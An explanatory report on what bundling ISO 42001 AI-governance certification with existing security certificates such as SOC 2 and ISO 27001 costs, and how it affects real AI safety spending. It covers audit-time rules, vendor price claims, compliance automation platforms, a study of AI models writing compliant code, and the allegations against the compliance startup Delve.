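# Bundled AI compliance: what cheap additional certificates do to real spending on AI safety

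## What is bundled AI compliance, and why might it affect safety?

Bundled AI compliance is the practice of earning an AI governance certificate with the safeguards, records and audits that a firm already maintains for its security certificates. Companies that sell software to other companies usually have to show, with documents from outside auditors, that they handle data securely. A firm that already has these documents can add a certificate for ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI introduced in December 2023, for a fraction of what a newcomer pays. It is unclear whether this makes AI safer, because the firm can spend the savings on testing its AI, on more certificates, or on something unrelated.

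In October 2026, Aventra Group, a technology provider in Kuala Lumpur, added ISO 42001 to its SOC 2 Type II report and ISO 27001 certificate, both of which cover security, and merged the three into one governance baseline. Judging by its press release, LiveNews.co.nz's *Among the Giants* (2026), the motive was sales. Procurement, legal and risk teams at large customers tend to delay new software for months while they review the vendor, and Aventra promises clients that they can now skip that review.

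Some buyers ask for such proof. Manimbo (2025), a principal at the audit firm Schellman, reports in *ISO 42001* that certain industries have started adding ISO 42001 requirements to the security questionnaires they send vendors, and that Microsoft has been updating its supplier programme to set conditions for vendors that use AI. A procurement floor is the minimum visible proof a buyer demands before it will sign, and AI governance is becoming part of that floor.

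### Controls, evidence and the two kinds of audit result

A control is a specific safeguard or procedure that a firm says it operates. In a quarterly review of access rights, for example, a manager goes through the list of people who can open each system and removes those who have left or changed jobs. ISO defines a control as a measure that "maintains and/or modifies risk" (Bureau of Indian Standards, *IS/ISO/IEC 42001:2023*, 2024, an edition identical to the international text). According to a note under the definition, controls may not always have the effect that people intend or assume.

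Control evidence is a record showing that a control exists or works, such as a signed access review, a log, or an export of a system's settings. Auditors rely heavily on these records, though they also interview staff and watch procedures. A signed access review is useful to an auditor of information security, and also to an auditor of AI management if the firm's AI models sit behind the same logins. Firms track such overlaps in a control mapping, a table that shows which requirements of several standards one control can satisfy. In bundled compliance, a firm uses that table to meet several standards with one shared set of controls and evidence.

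An audit gives a firm either a certification or an attestation. A certification is a statement by an outside body that the firm meets a published standard. An attestation is a report in which an accountant gives an opinion on the firm's controls. Salespeople blur the difference, and the phrase "SOC 2 certified" is common even though a SOC 2 audit produces an attestation.

### SOC 2, ISO 27001, ISO 42001 and the NIST framework

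SOC 2 is an attestation, mostly for American cloud and software companies, on how well a company protects its customers' data. The company pays a licensed accounting firm to examine its controls against the Trust Services Criteria. The American Institute of Certified Public Accountants maintains these criteria, which cover security, availability, processing integrity, confidentiality and privacy. A Type II report, the kind Aventra holds, covers how the controls worked over a period of months.

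ISO 27001 is the international standard for information security management. A firm that follows it identifies the risks to its information and addresses them with controls such as encryption and access restrictions. Private companies called certification bodies audit firms and issue the certificates, and the firm that wants the certificate pays them.

ISO 42001 applies the same approach to any organisation that develops, provides or uses AI. Its annex lists 38 reference controls on matters such as impact assessment, data quality, event logs and suppliers. The firm again pays a certification body to issue the certificate.

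The AI Risk Management Framework from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), published in 2023, is voluntary guidance on how to govern, map, measure and manage the risks of AI. Nobody issues a certificate for it, so there is no certifier to pay. Manimbo thinks ISO 42001 has won more recognition partly because it gives firms a formal document to hand over. Manimbo's employer sells ISO 42001 audits, but the explanation is plausible, since a certificate gives a procurement team something to keep on file.

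Where there is an auditor, the audited firm chooses and pays it. Kline describes the same arrangement for ISO certificates in general in *ISO 9001 Certification Number*. The main check on this arrangement is accreditation, in which national bodies, such as UKAS in Britain, inspect the certification bodies. Sigman (2025), also of Schellman, writes in *ISO 42001* that accreditation bodies sit in on an audit, review the certifier's methods and its teams' competence, and repeat the process every year. ISO (2025) has since published a separate standard, ISO/IEC 42006, with extra requirements for bodies that certify AI management systems. Accreditation is optional, however, and Sigman recalls an organisation that announced it was the first to hold an ISO 42001 certificate before the final text of the standard was published.

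### Why the standards fit together

ISO writes its management-system standards on a common template, the harmonized structure, which gives them the same clause numbers, clause titles and core definitions, and much of the same text. Whether the standard concerns quality, security, privacy or AI, clauses 4 to 10 cover the organisation's context, leadership, planning, support, operation, performance evaluation and improvement, in that order. A firm with ISO 27001 therefore already has an internal audit programme (clause 9.2), regular reviews of the results by top managers (clause 9.3), a system for controlling documents and a procedure for correcting faults. To add ISO 42001, it extends each of these to cover AI. Sigman names risk assessment, internal audit, incident response and performance monitoring as the areas where existing controls carry over best.

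The audits can also be combined. The first stage of an ISO 42001 audit takes a day or two and covers the design of the system and its documents. The second takes one to three weeks and covers how the system operates. The certificate lasts three years, with a shorter surveillance audit in the second and third years. ISO 27001 follows the same cycle, so one auditor can do both at once. Dynascale, a technology group on the Isle of Man, did this in 2026. iomtoday.co.im's *Isle of Man firm secures ISO certification for AI governance* (2026) reports that the British Assessment Bureau awarded it both certificates after one combined audit and found nothing to correct. SOC 2 doesn't follow the ISO template, but accountants can test AI controls alongside the security controls and include them in the same report, which Manimbo calls "SOC 2+".

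Some of the work is new. BSI's *ISO/IEC 27001 certified?*, a British certifier's pitch to its existing security clients, says that an ISO 27001 scope does not automatically cover AI. The firm has to write a separate scope statement, identify its AI systems, datasets and pipelines, and address risks outside information security, such as biased outputs or staff who trust the AI too much. BSI has an interest in selling the second certificate, but the text of the standard supports this point. The price evidence addresses how much of the total work is new and what it costs.

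### What an ISO 42001 certificate covers

These ISO documents are all management-system standards, which prescribe how a firm organises its work on an issue but not the results it must achieve. Under the planning clauses of ISO 42001, for example, the firm sets its own criteria for which risks are acceptable. It assesses its AI systems against those criteria, decides which controls it needs, and compares its choice with the 38 in the annex, none of which is compulsory in itself. It then writes a statement of applicability, in which it lists the controls and justifies including or excluding each one. A designated manager approves the plan and accepts whatever risk remains.

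Testing works the same way. Control A.6.2.4 requires a firm to define and document how it will verify and validate an AI system, and to specify criteria for using those measures, but it sets no pass mark. A firm that tries its customer-service chatbot on fifty questions and a firm that pays outsiders to attack the same chatbot for a month could in principle both conform, if each can defend its choice from its own risk assessment. Manimbo confirms that the standard does not specifically mandate red teaming (attacking one's own system to find its weak points), though firms must still assess vulnerabilities before and during use. Of the 38 controls, 25 contain an instruction to document something.

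The standard requires more than paperwork. A certified firm has to carry out its risk plan, verify that the plan is effective, and ensure that the data in its AI systems meet its written quality requirements. An auditor who takes the second stage of the audit seriously can catch a firm that does none of this, but the auditor judges the firm against criteria it set itself.

The certificates have stated limits. One from April 2026, which the Danish company Auditdata (2026) has put online, covers the use of AI in software development, consulting and internal processes, and does not allow the holder to label products with it. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, holds an ISO 42001 certificate that covered four named services when it was announced. Lagonsin (2026), in *Suprema wins AI governance certification for access control*, explains that the standard tests how an organisation governs AI, not how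 well its products perform. Suprema, a South Korean maker of face and fingerprint readers, added ISO 42001 to its security and privacy certificates. Its chief executive said customers need to know that the AI is accurate as well as responsibly governed, but the certificate is evidence only of responsible governance.

Few firms hold an ISO 42001 certificate yet, and the number is hard to pin down. The ISO Survey, an annual count of certificates now published by Global ACI, the world association of accreditation bodies, did not cover ISO 42001 until its 2025 edition, which came out in October 2026. Global ACI's *ISO Survey 2025* (2026) gives a total of more than 3.28 million valid certificates across all the standards it covers at the end of 2025. The three largest standards, on quality, the environment and workplace safety, account for about 2.95 million of these. That leaves some 330,000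 for everything else, including ISO 27001, which had 96,709 in the 2024 edition according to GlobalSTD (2025). Aventra's press release puts the number of ISO 42001 holders at fewer than 400 worldwide, but it cites no source, and Aventra has reason to prefer a low figure because it advertises being one of the few holders.

Even the official count is incomplete. It leaves out unaccredited certificates, and the 2024 edition drew on CertSearch, a database that German certifiers don't have to use, according to *No obligation to use the IAF CertSearch database* from DAkkS, the German accreditation body.

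### Safety work and the record of it

Substantive safety investment is the money, staff and computing that a firm uses to find and reduce the harm an AI system can do, as distinct from documenting that work. The same project often includes both, and an auditor will mostly see the documentation.

| Safety work | A record of it |
|---|---|
| Running a model on thousands of risky requests and scoring the answers | The test plan and its criteria |
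| Paying outsiders to break the model's safeguards | Their contract and final report |
| Retraining the model or removing a feature after a failure | A closed entry in the corrective-action log |
| Watching the live system and acting on alerts | A screenshot of the monitoring dashboard |
| Delaying a release until a fault is gone | A signed deployment checklist |

Suppose a firm sells software that ranks job applicants. If its impact assessment notes that the ranking could disadvantage older people, names someone responsible, and sets a review date, the firm has some evidence that it meets the control on impact assessment. The safety work would involve testing the system on pairs of applications that differ only in the applicant's age, measuring the gap in their rankings, changing the model, and keeping the product off the market in the meantime. The delay may well cost the most, in lost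 sales, but that cost will not appear in any compliance budget, so substantive safety investment is hard to measure from outside the firm.

The columns overlap somewhat. Event logs are evidence for an auditor and also the first thing an engineer needs after an accident. A risk assessment can be a formality, or it can lead the firm to run a test it would otherwise have skipped.

### Three possible effects

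Cheap certificates could displace safety work. The people who would test an AI system and the managers who would read the results have limited time, and getting a certificate takes some of it. More important, a vendor that has met buyers' minimum requirements may find that further testing would not win it more customers. But certificates displace safety work only if the firm would otherwise have done that work.

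Bundled certificates could also support safety work. A firm that has gone through ISO 42001 has a person responsible for its AI systems, a channel for reporting concerns and a list of the systems, which makes them easier to test. The standard also requires top management to provide the resources that the AI management system needs, and an engineer can cite this when asking for a testing budget. If reusing evidence lowers the price of certification, more firms will put these things in place, and those that would have paid the full price will have money left over, though they would still have to decide to spend it on safety.

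The remaining possibility is that the vendor behaves exactly as before and only the buyer's information changes. The buyer learns that a management system exists, which is useful, but less so if a careless firm can get the certificate as easily as a careful one. The buyer may also do less checking of its own. Aventra says its clients can skip months of their own review. If some of those reviews would have found a real fault in the software, clients will now miss it, even though the vendor is no worse than before.

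## How much does one more certificate cost?

A firm that adds a certificate to the ones it holds pays for the work that only the new standard requires, and for the audit. It has already paid for the rest. In symbols, the total for several standards is

total cost = F + (v₁ + a₁) + (v₂ + a₂) + …

F is the one-time shared work, such as setting up document control or training an internal auditor. Each v is the work specific to one standard, and each a is the time its audit takes. The marginal cost of a certificate is what one more costs a firm that already holds others. Here it is v + a, because the firm has already done the shared work. Economists call the savings from doing several things together rather than separately economies of scope.

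Suppose F is 600 hours and, for every standard, v is 150 hours and a is 50. The first certificate takes 800 hours and each later one takes 200. Four certificates take 1,400 hours, or 350 each. The numbers are invented, but they illustrate why a firm with one certificate has good reason to consider a second.

AI may not fit this pattern. For the firm that sells software for ranking job applicants, 150 hours may be enough if it lists its AI systems, fills in an impact assessment from a template and adapts its policies. If it also tests the software for age bias and fixes what it finds, v could easily reach 900. The AI certificate would then take 950 hours, more than the firm spent on its first certificate.

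| Approach to the AI certificate | Specific work (v) | Audit (a) | Cost of adding it | Average over four certificates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light | 150 | 50 | 200 | 350 |
| Thorough | 900 | 50 | 950 | 538 |

Reuse can bring the cost of another certificate down to v + a, but no further. A very low quote therefore means that v is low too, possibly because nobody plans to do much AI-specific work. There are also innocent explanations. A firm that only uses an off-the-shelf chatbot has little to test, and a firm that tested its models thoroughly before it thought about certificates has already done the expensive part and only needs to write it up.

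### What an ISO 27001 firm can reuse

Most of the shared work is on the parts of the management system common to ISO 42001 and ISO 27001. *What Does ISO 42001 Certification Actually Cost?*, from the British compliance software seller ISMS.online, advises ISO 27001 holders to extend those parts instead of rebuilding them. ISO/IEC 42006, the standard for AI certifiers, also allows a firm to combine its AI documents with those for security, privacy, risk and quality, as long as the auditor can clearly identify the AI management system and see how it connects to the others. The text of that standard appears in *Artificial Intelligence Management System (AIMS) Documentation Review Report* (2026), a checklist from NABCB, India's accreditation board for certifiers.

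The 38 reference controls in ISO 42001's annex give a rough idea of how much work remains for a firm that already has ISO 27001. Thirteen of them cover policies, roles and reporting lines, resources, and relations with suppliers and customers. For these, the firm will usually have something similar to build on, such as a supplier policy or an inventory of its systems. The other 25 cover the impact of AI systems on people, the stages of building and running them, the data that goes into them, what users are told, and responsible use. A security team will be familiar with a few of these, particularly event logging, but not with most. This count doesn't measure hours of work, and since none of the controls is compulsory, some of the 25 may cost the firm nothing.

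*ISO 42001 Cost*, by the Australian certification marketplace CertBetter, describes a Melbourne financial technology company in this position. The company used AI for credit decisions and had strong ISO 27001 controls, but nothing on transparency, explainability or impact assessment. A consultant charged $12,000 for a four-day gap analysis, which compares what a firm has with what the standard requires. CertBetter thinks the money was well spent because the analysis stopped the company from writing new documents for controls it already had.

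The specific work also recurs more often in AI than in security. When a firm retrains a model on new data or changes what the model does, it must reassess the impact and update its documents. CertBetter knows of firms that employ someone full-time to keep these records current. The formula above covers only the first round. Over three years, a firm that changes its models every month will spend more on v than one that buys a finished tool.

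Auditors also reuse their skills. The Japanese edition of ISO/IEC 42006, the Japanese Standards Association's *JIS Q 42006*, requires each auditor to have four years of full-time experience in information technology or data protection, but only one year of work related to AI systems. For up to two years from 2026, auditors can count three ISO 27001 audits in place of the three ISO 42001 audits normally needed to lead a team. This is a sensible way to start, since few people had audited anyone against ISO 42001 when the rules came out, but it means that auditors whose experience is in security will lead some of the first AI audits.

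### Limits on shorter audits

The certifier can't simply choose how long an audit takes. Sensiba's *Calculating Headcount for ISO/IEC 42001 Audits* gives a table of audit days that Sensiba, an audit firm, attributes to ISO/IEC 42006. The number depends on how many people work on AI and on the firm's role. Some rows from it:

| People working on AI | Developer, provider or user of AI | Producer of AI | Several roles |
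|---|---|---|---|
| 1–10 | 3.5 days | 5 days | 6.5 days |
| 46–65 | 7 days | 10 days | 13 days |
| 126–175 | 9 days | 13 days | 17.5 days |

Sensiba describes a producer as responsible for the whole life cycle of a product that uses AI. Contractors count towards the headcount, and people who work only partly on AI count for the hours they spend on it. Certifiers then adjust the figure. NSAI, Ireland's standards body, applies percentage modifiers for regulated sectors, complex systems, sensitive uses and third-party arrangements.

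None of this depends on how much safety work the firm has done. Two firms with the same headcount, role and type of product get about the same number of audit days, even if one put 150 hours into AI-specific work and the other 900. Auditors work from samples, and the certifier must tell the client so at the closing meeting. The price of the audit is therefore weak evidence of v.

When a firm wants several certificates at once, the main rule is the International Accreditation Forum's *Application of ISO/IEC 17021 for Audits of Integrated Management Systems* (2023), known as MD 11. The forum is an association of accreditation bodies. The certifier calculates the audit time for each standard separately, adds the results, and may then reduce the total by up to 20%. The time can also go up if the combined audit is more complex than separate ones would be.

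How much of the 20% a firm gets depends on two percentages. The first measures how far the firm has integrated its management systems, with one set of documents, one internal audit programme and one management review. The second measures how many of the standards each auditor is qualified for. In IAF's example, three auditors cover three standards. One is qualified for all three, one for two, and one for a single standard. The calculation counts only the qualifications beyond each person's first, so the team has three out of a possible six, or 50%. With that team, even a fully integrated firm gets only 10% off. A firm less than 20% integrated gets nothing, however qualified its auditors are.

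In the invented example, four audits of 50 hours take 200 hours, and the maximum reduction saves 40, which is under 3% of the 1,400 hours the firm spends overall. The discount is larger relative to the second certificate alone. Two audits take 80 hours instead of 100, so the second adds 30 hours instead of 50. Still, nearly all of the saving from bundling comes from F, the client's own preparation, rather than from the auditor.

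Certifiers can combine reductions in audit time. In *Maximum reduction of audit time* (2019), European Accreditation, the association of European accreditation bodies, accepted a calculation in which a certifier first cuts 30% under a separate IAF rule, MD 5, and then cuts 20% of what remains under MD 11, for a total reduction of 44%. It reasoned that MD 5 adjusts for the characteristics of the organisation and MD 11 for not having to repeat the common parts, but added that the certifier must still leave enough time for a complete audit. ANSI's *What Are IAF Mandatory Documents?* explains that MD 5 covers quality, environmental, and health and safety systems, so the 44% figure does not automatically apply to bundles of security and AI systems.

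Limits like these can become defaults. A question to European Accreditation (2024) describes a certifier of IT service management, where the maximum reduction is 30%. The certifier had built a tool that gave a reduction of exactly 30% in 95% of cases. The tool awarded so many points for factors such as prior certification and combined audits that a client could have 10% added for complex processes and still get the maximum reduction.

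ISO 27001 audits have their own rules on time, set out in ISO/IEC 27006-1. According to TÜV NORD CERT, a German certifier, this standard applies to every audit that begins after 31 March 2026. The new edition includes a revised method for counting staff who do identical work and new requirements for audit time when a firm extends the scope of its certificate, according to IAF (2024). A firm might extend the scope to bring its AI systems inside its security management.

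For AI the rules are stricter, at least on paper. Under the ISO/IEC 42006 text in NABCB's checklist, certifiers may combine an AI audit with others only if this does not harm the AI audit's quality. They may divide the calculated time among the auditors but may not reduce the total. They also may not do preliminary work for a client that would justify a shorter certification audit. It isn't clear how the ban on reducing the total fits with MD 11. A certifier could apply the ban only to the calculation for the AI part, then take 20% off the combined sum. On a stricter reading, only the security part can be shortened. For most small firms the difference is a day or two, which matters little for cost but is a sizeable share of the time an outsider spends looking at the firm's AI.

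### What sellers charge and how much they say firms save

The available prices come from companies that sell certification or related products and services. ISMS.online and Vanta sell compliance automation platforms, which collect control evidence for auditors, and CertBetter makes money by matching clients with consultants and certifiers.

| Source | First audit | Yearly follow-up audit | Whole first certification |
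|---|---|---|---|
| ISMS.online | £5,000–£21,000 | £1,500–£5,000 | £8,000 to more than £50,000 |
| Vanta | $7,000–$20,000 | $3,500–$9,000 | Several thousand to more than $75,000 |
| CertBetter | $20,000–$40,000 (one American certifier) | $13,000–$20,000 (same certifier) | $73,000 to more than $353,000 in three examples |

These ranges are too wide to budget from. Vanta's *How much does it cost to get ISO 42001 certified?* describes its data as anecdotal and gives the low end of the audit fee as $7,000 in one place and $5,000 in another. CertBetter gets the standard's launch date wrong by two months. Its smallest example is a 30-person company that uses other firms' AI tools and spends $73,000 in the first year. ISMS.online gives a typical cost of £8,000 to £15,000 for a company of that size, which is less than half as much even if CertBetter's figure is in Australian dollars.

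Much of the gap comes from what each seller includes in its total. CertBetter's $73,000 includes $25,000 for consultants and $22,000 for 150 hours of the company's own time. ISMS.online lists consultants as an extra £4,000 to £22,500 on top of its total, and recommends its software as a replacement for them. The audit is 30–40% of the bill according to ISMS.online and about a quarter in CertBetter's example.

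By Vanta's illustrative prices, a firm with up to 20 people involved pays $5,000 for the first audit and $2,500 for a follow-up audit in each of the next two years, or $10,000 over the three-year cycle.

ISMS.online says that firms with an existing information security system typically save 30–40% on implementation costs, and that integration can cut implementation time by 40–60%. CertBetter describes a single case, a Brisbane healthcare company with ISO 27001 and ISO 9001 (the quality standard) that paid $35,000 in total for ISO 42001. It estimates that a similar company with no certificates would have paid $70,000–$90,000, which implies a saving of 50–61%. The comparison company is hypothetical, and CertBetter's founder was involved in the work.

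These percentages can be converted back into hours. If implementation takes F + v hours without an earlier certificate and v hours with one, the share saved is F/(F + v). With F at 600 hours, v is 1,400 hours for a saving of 30%, 900 for 40% and 400 for 60%. The light version of the example, with v at 150 hours, would save 80%. ISMS.online's lower figure is therefore consistent with a second certificate that takes more new work than reused work, much like the thorough version above.

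The calculation assumes that an existing certificate saves the firm all of F, which is too generous, because someone still has to extend each policy and audit programme to AI. If only part of F carries over, the same percentage saving implies less AI-specific work. The calculation is no more reliable than the sellers' percentages, but it helps in interpreting a quote. A seller who promises 80% off the usual implementation cost is offering about twice the saving ISMS.online claims, so the buyer should ask which AI-specific work the price includes.

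CertBetter warns that a consultant who quotes $15,000 for complete implementation is either supplying only templates or doesn't understand what the standard requires. It has a reason to say so, since its business depends on firms hiring good consultants. In line with the formula, it also says that a firm using Microsoft Copilot with little customisation needs not much more than a usage policy and an impact assessment, while a firm that trains its own models for hiring or lending needs model validation, bias testing and continuous monitoring.

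A company can also lower the price by narrowing the certificate's scope. A Perth manufacturer paid $18,000 for an audit to certify only its predictive maintenance system. Six months later it introduced AI in quality control and needed another audit to widen the certificate. The low first price was legitimate, but a buyer who didn't read the scope could have thought the certificate covered all the company's AI.

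Independent evidence on how much existing capabilities save is older and comes from environmental management. *Predicting the cost of environmental management system adoption* (Darnall and Edwards, 2006) used survey data from organisations that had documented their adoption costs over three years. These systems manage pollution and waste, much as an ISO 42001 system manages AI. Publicly traded facilities had stronger complementary capabilities before they started, and lower adoption costs, than privately owned and government facilities.

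This supports the idea that a firm pays less for a new management system when it already has the skills and routines to run one. The organisations recorded the costs themselves, which is better than relying on a seller. But ownership also correlates with other differences between facilities, such as access to money, and an environmental system reuses different capabilities from an AI one. The finding doesn't show how large the saving is for AI, or whether the facilities with cheaper systems polluted less.

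### The cost of complying with the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act, which is mandatory, has better-known cost estimates. Its strictest requirements apply only to "high-risk" systems and the riskiest general-purpose models. *Red Teaming AI Policy* (Yew, Marino and Venkatasubramanian, 2025) cites estimates of up to €400,000 to bring some systems into compliance, and of up to 17% on top of development costs. It treats the two figures as equivalent, but they match only for a system that costs about €2.35 million to develop.

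Both numbers date from a 2021 argument over the draft law. The 17% comes from a study that the Centre for European Policy Studies (CEPS), a Brussels think tank, and its partners wrote for the European Commission. The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank critical of the draft, used that study to argue that a small firm with one high-risk system could pay up to €400,000. CEPS objected that the 17% assumed a developer that was not already doing any of the required work, and that it applied only to high-risk systems, a small share of the total.

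The dispute is partly about v. If a developer would have tested its system, documented its data and monitored the results without any law, the law adds little cost beyond the paperwork and the assessment. If the developer would have done none of this, the law makes it pay for everything, and the high figures become plausible. Anyone who quotes 17% as the cost of the AI Act assumes that firms start with no safety work at all.

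Yew and colleagues are interested in the figures because high compliance costs give firms a reason to look for ways around the law. Fines of up to €35 million or 7% of global revenue also give firms a reason to stay within the letter of the law. They argue that the result is "avoision", conduct that is technically legal but defeats the law's purpose. In one of their examples, a firm adds a human who nominally reviews an AI system's output so that it can argue the law does not cover the system. Most of their cases are hypotheses supported by precedents from other fields, because firms have had little time to react to the Act.

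If they are right, lower compliance costs would weaken the motive for avoision, which favours bundling. But bundling mostly lowers F, and the AI-specific testing that a reluctant firm would most want to avoid costs as much as before.

### Small firms and the first certificate

The discount for an additional certificate goes to firms that already have one. A newcomer pays F in full. In the invented example, the first certificate takes 800 hours, almost half a working year for one person, and a company of ten may be unable to spare someone for that long. Small firms also need more audit time relative to their size. In Sensiba's table, an AI developer with ten people working on AI needs 3.5 audit days and one with 175 needs 9, so the smaller firm needs about seven times as much audit time per person working on AI.

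Asadi, Biering and colleagues (2025), in *No Silver Bullet*, interviewed 16 people at 15 small and medium-sized Danish software firms between November 2023 and January 2024. The interviews were about security and took place before ISO 42001 could have had much influence. The researchers found participants through social media and their own contacts. Several participants described price as one of the main barriers to certification, and some thought a certificate was unrealistic for a firm with few resources. Others complained that regular audits were bureaucratic and made them change internal processes without any obvious benefit.

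Going without a certificate also takes work. Large customers send security questionnaires of 75 to 300 questions, each slightly different from the last, and participants found answering them so repetitive that they would rather have had a certificate. When one participant's small client asked for certification because its own customers wanted it, the participant replied that the client would have to pay for it.

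Some firms do the work and skip the certificate. Vanta recommends something like this to small organisations with low-risk uses of AI, which can start with an inventory of their systems, a basic classification of risks and clear responsibilities, and leave the audit for later. One of the Danish firms had just finished a project to comply with ISO 27001, and a check found that it did. It did not apply for certification, which its representative called "simply too expensive". Certification also carried a risk, because customers would notice if the firm ever let the certificate lapse. Most customers were happy to see the documents and reports instead, but the representative recalled one who liked the firm's platform and whose data protection officer would not allow the purchase without SOC 2 or something similar.

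## What do compliance automation platforms do, and how can they fail?

Compliance automation platforms do much of the clerical work of preparing for an audit. Without one, an employee takes screenshots of cloud settings, exports lists of user accounts, files everything by requirement and walks the auditor through it. Bandara, Gunaratna and colleagues (2026) estimate in *AI Trust OS* that this work takes more than 100 hours per audit cycle. Vanta, Drata and Secureframe were among the first companies to sell these platforms.

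### From connection to audit report

The firm first connects the platform to systems it already uses, such as AWS for cloud computing, Okta for staff logins and GitHub for code. The platform reads their settings on a schedule and compares each one with a rule. If a rule requires everyone to use a second login step and one engineer's account lacks it, the check fails and the platform sends an alert. This is a real test of a control, and it is better than a yearly screenshot because the firm learns of the fault in March instead of at the audit in November.

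Scheduled checks work best when a control depends on a setting. In a quarterly access review, the software can compare the accounts with the staff list and find someone who left in May but can still log in. It can't determine whether an analyst who moved to marketing still needs the customer database. A manager has to decide that, and if the manager clicks "approve" without looking, the platform still records the review as completed.

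The platform also supplies templates for policies, risk registers and staff training. These save time, since password policies, for example, differ little from firm to firm. But a template only describes a control, and someone still has to implement it.

The platform then maps each check to controls in different standards. If a check confirms that a firm's systems keep logs, for example, the platform can count the result towards SOC 2's criterion on monitoring, ISO 27001's control on logging and ISO 42001's control on event logs. A record of who signed in may satisfy the two security standards, but ISO 42001's control covers events in the AI system itself. If the mapping treats the two kinds of log as equivalent, the platform shows the ISO 42001 control as met even if the firm doesn't log those events.

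The auditor then logs in to a portal, looks at the evidence for each control, asks for more and draws samples. As an outsider, the auditor can still catch a bad mapping or a careless review if they open the records instead of just counting the controls marked complete.

Since 2025, sellers have added AI agents. The business magazine Inc. says the startup Delve's selling point is agents that collect evidence, write reports and monitor compliance gaps. An agent that drafts a policy produces a document faster, while one that tries to open a file it shouldn't have access to and records the result tests a control. Sellers call both "agentic" compliance in their sales material, so a buyer has to ask which kind is on offer.

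| Step | What it produces | Does it test a control? |
|---|---|---|
| Connecting systems | Access to their settings | No |
| Scheduled check | A pass or fail for each setting | Yes, if the setting is the control |
| Template policy | A description of a control | No |
| Staff task, such as an access review | A record that someone completed it | Only if the person did the work |
| Control mapping | One result filed under several standards | No |
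| Auditor's portal | Evidence for the auditor | Only if the auditor examines it |
| AI agent | Drafts, answers or check results | Only if it runs a check |

Platforms can also miss whole systems. Bandara and colleagues describe "shadow AI", meaning AI features that engineers put into live products without telling the security team. A platform can show that every connected system passes even when the firm's riskiest model isn't connected to it.

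### Proving a control and operating it

The work specific to a standard, v in the earlier formula, consists of operating the controls and proving to an auditor that they operate. Platforms mostly make proving this cheaper.

In the earlier example, a light approach to the AI certificate took 150 hours of specific work and a thorough one took 900. Suppose that both include 150 hours of documentation, so the thorough firm spends its other 750 hours testing and fixing its product. A platform that halves the documentation saves each firm 75 hours, which is half of the light firm's specific work but only a twelfth of the thorough firm's. The figures are invented, but whenever software speeds up documentation more than testing, the firm that does the least safety work saves the largest percentage of its hours.

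Software can also make controls cheaper to operate, and AI coding tools are the clearest example. *Can AI Write Compliant Code, and to What Extent?* (2026), a study Vanta published in August, tested whether AI models include security controls in the code they write. Three Anthropic models, Claude Fable 5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Opus 5, each did four programming tasks twice, once from a plain description and once with an added sentence saying that the data was sensitive and the code was subject to SOC 2. The researchers scored the 24 results against checklists of 12 to 15 items, each tied to a SOC 2 criterion.

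| Task | Items met without security instructions | Items met with the SOC 2 sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Login service | 79–86% | 86–89% |
| Database configuration | 77–88% | 100% |
| File upload with personal data | 50–75% | 92–100% |
| Cloud storage tool | 47–50% | 87–100% |

So one sentence was enough to get most of the missing controls. The paper's abstract reports a gain of 23 to 50 percentage points, but that range excludes the login service, where the two older models gained 4 points on average and Fable 5 gained nothing. No login service offered a second login step, even with the SOC 2 sentence. The researchers think the models add a control unasked when it is a normal part of writing that kind of code. Code that stores passwords normally scrambles them, but securing a cloud storage area takes several extra commands that the task doesn't require. They reached this explanation after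 seeing the results and present it as a hypothesis. The storage scores also overstate the danger somewhat, because AWS now switches on two of the missing protections by default.

Without security instructions, Fable 5 wrote an upload service that let outsiders run their own code on the server and download files without logging in. Opus 4.8's version also allowed downloads without a login, and had a page that listed every user's name and email address. The researchers' first list of insecure practices missed all of these holes. They found them about two weeks later, after adding five more kinds of fault to the list and checking the same files again. The versions written with the SOC 2 sentence had none of these holes.

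Vanta sells compliance software and published an instruction file for AI coding tools alongside the study, so it has an interest in the result. Each combination of model, task and prompt also ran only once, all the models came from one company, and nobody ran the code to see whether the controls worked. Still, the gains on storage and uploads are too large to be due to chance. A firm whose developers use these models can get many security controls at almost no cost, but it still has to check that the code includes them.

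That check can also go wrong. The researchers compared human review with a simple scanner that searches code for telltale text. The scanner credited 157 of 216 items and the humans credited 169, so most of the scanner's errors were failing good code. But it also passed a database set up to discard its data if deleted outside the live system, because the code calculated the risky setting instead of stating it outright. The study did not test commercial scanners, which may do better.

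### What DeepDelver alleged about Delve

In 2026 Delve became the best-known case of alleged fraud in this market. Two MIT dropouts, Karun Kaushik and Selin Kocalar, founded it in 2023. It went through the startup programme Y Combinator and, according to Inc., raised $32 million at a $300 million valuation in July 2025. Kocalar later claimed to Inc. that Delve had more than 1,000 customers.

In late December 2025, hundreds of Delve's clients received an anonymous email saying that the company had left a spreadsheet of their audit reports open to the public and that the reports were fraudulent. On 19 March 2026, DeepDelver, a pseudonymous employee of one of those clients, published a long analysis of the leaked files on Substack. The analysis, *Delve* (DeepDelver, 2026), makes three main allegations.

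One allegation is that Delve invented evidence. According to DeepDelver, the platform offered minutes of board meetings that never took place, three ready-made security incidents for the simulation exercise and ten default risks, and clients only had to click "accept". A public page listed the client's security measures before the client had done any work. Delve also allegedly marked security tasks as passed for some of DeepDelver's colleagues who had never completed them, using the same boilerplate evidence for each person.

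DeepDelver also alleges that Delve produced near-identical reports. The leak contained 494 draft SOC 2 reports, and 493 of them included the same sentence about device security. Shared wording can be innocent, since platforms supply control descriptions and auditors reuse test procedures, but this sentence comes from the section where each company is supposed to describe its own systems.

The most serious allegation is that Delve wrote the auditors' conclusions. Some drafts contained test results and a final verdict before the client had supplied a description of its company. All 259 Type II drafts had the same findings on four controls, which the auditor supposedly could not test because nothing relevant had happened. If so, no client had a change in key staff or lost a customer during the period. Copied text is a much more likely explanation, because even if each firm had a 95% chance of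 no change in key staff, the chance of no change at all 259 would be about one in 590,000.

But these were drafts. If the auditors did their own tests and rewrote the conclusions before signing, the final reports could be sound despite Delve's bad template. DeepDelver alleges that audit firms signed the template without real checks. Settling this would require comparing the drafts with the signed reports and the auditors' working papers. DeepDelver's analysis of Delve clients' public security pages is easier to check. It found that 321 of 322 pages listed identical controls, according to Oliver's *SOC 2 as a Service or a Scam*. Oliver, an accountant, takes the allegations seriously but has not verified them.

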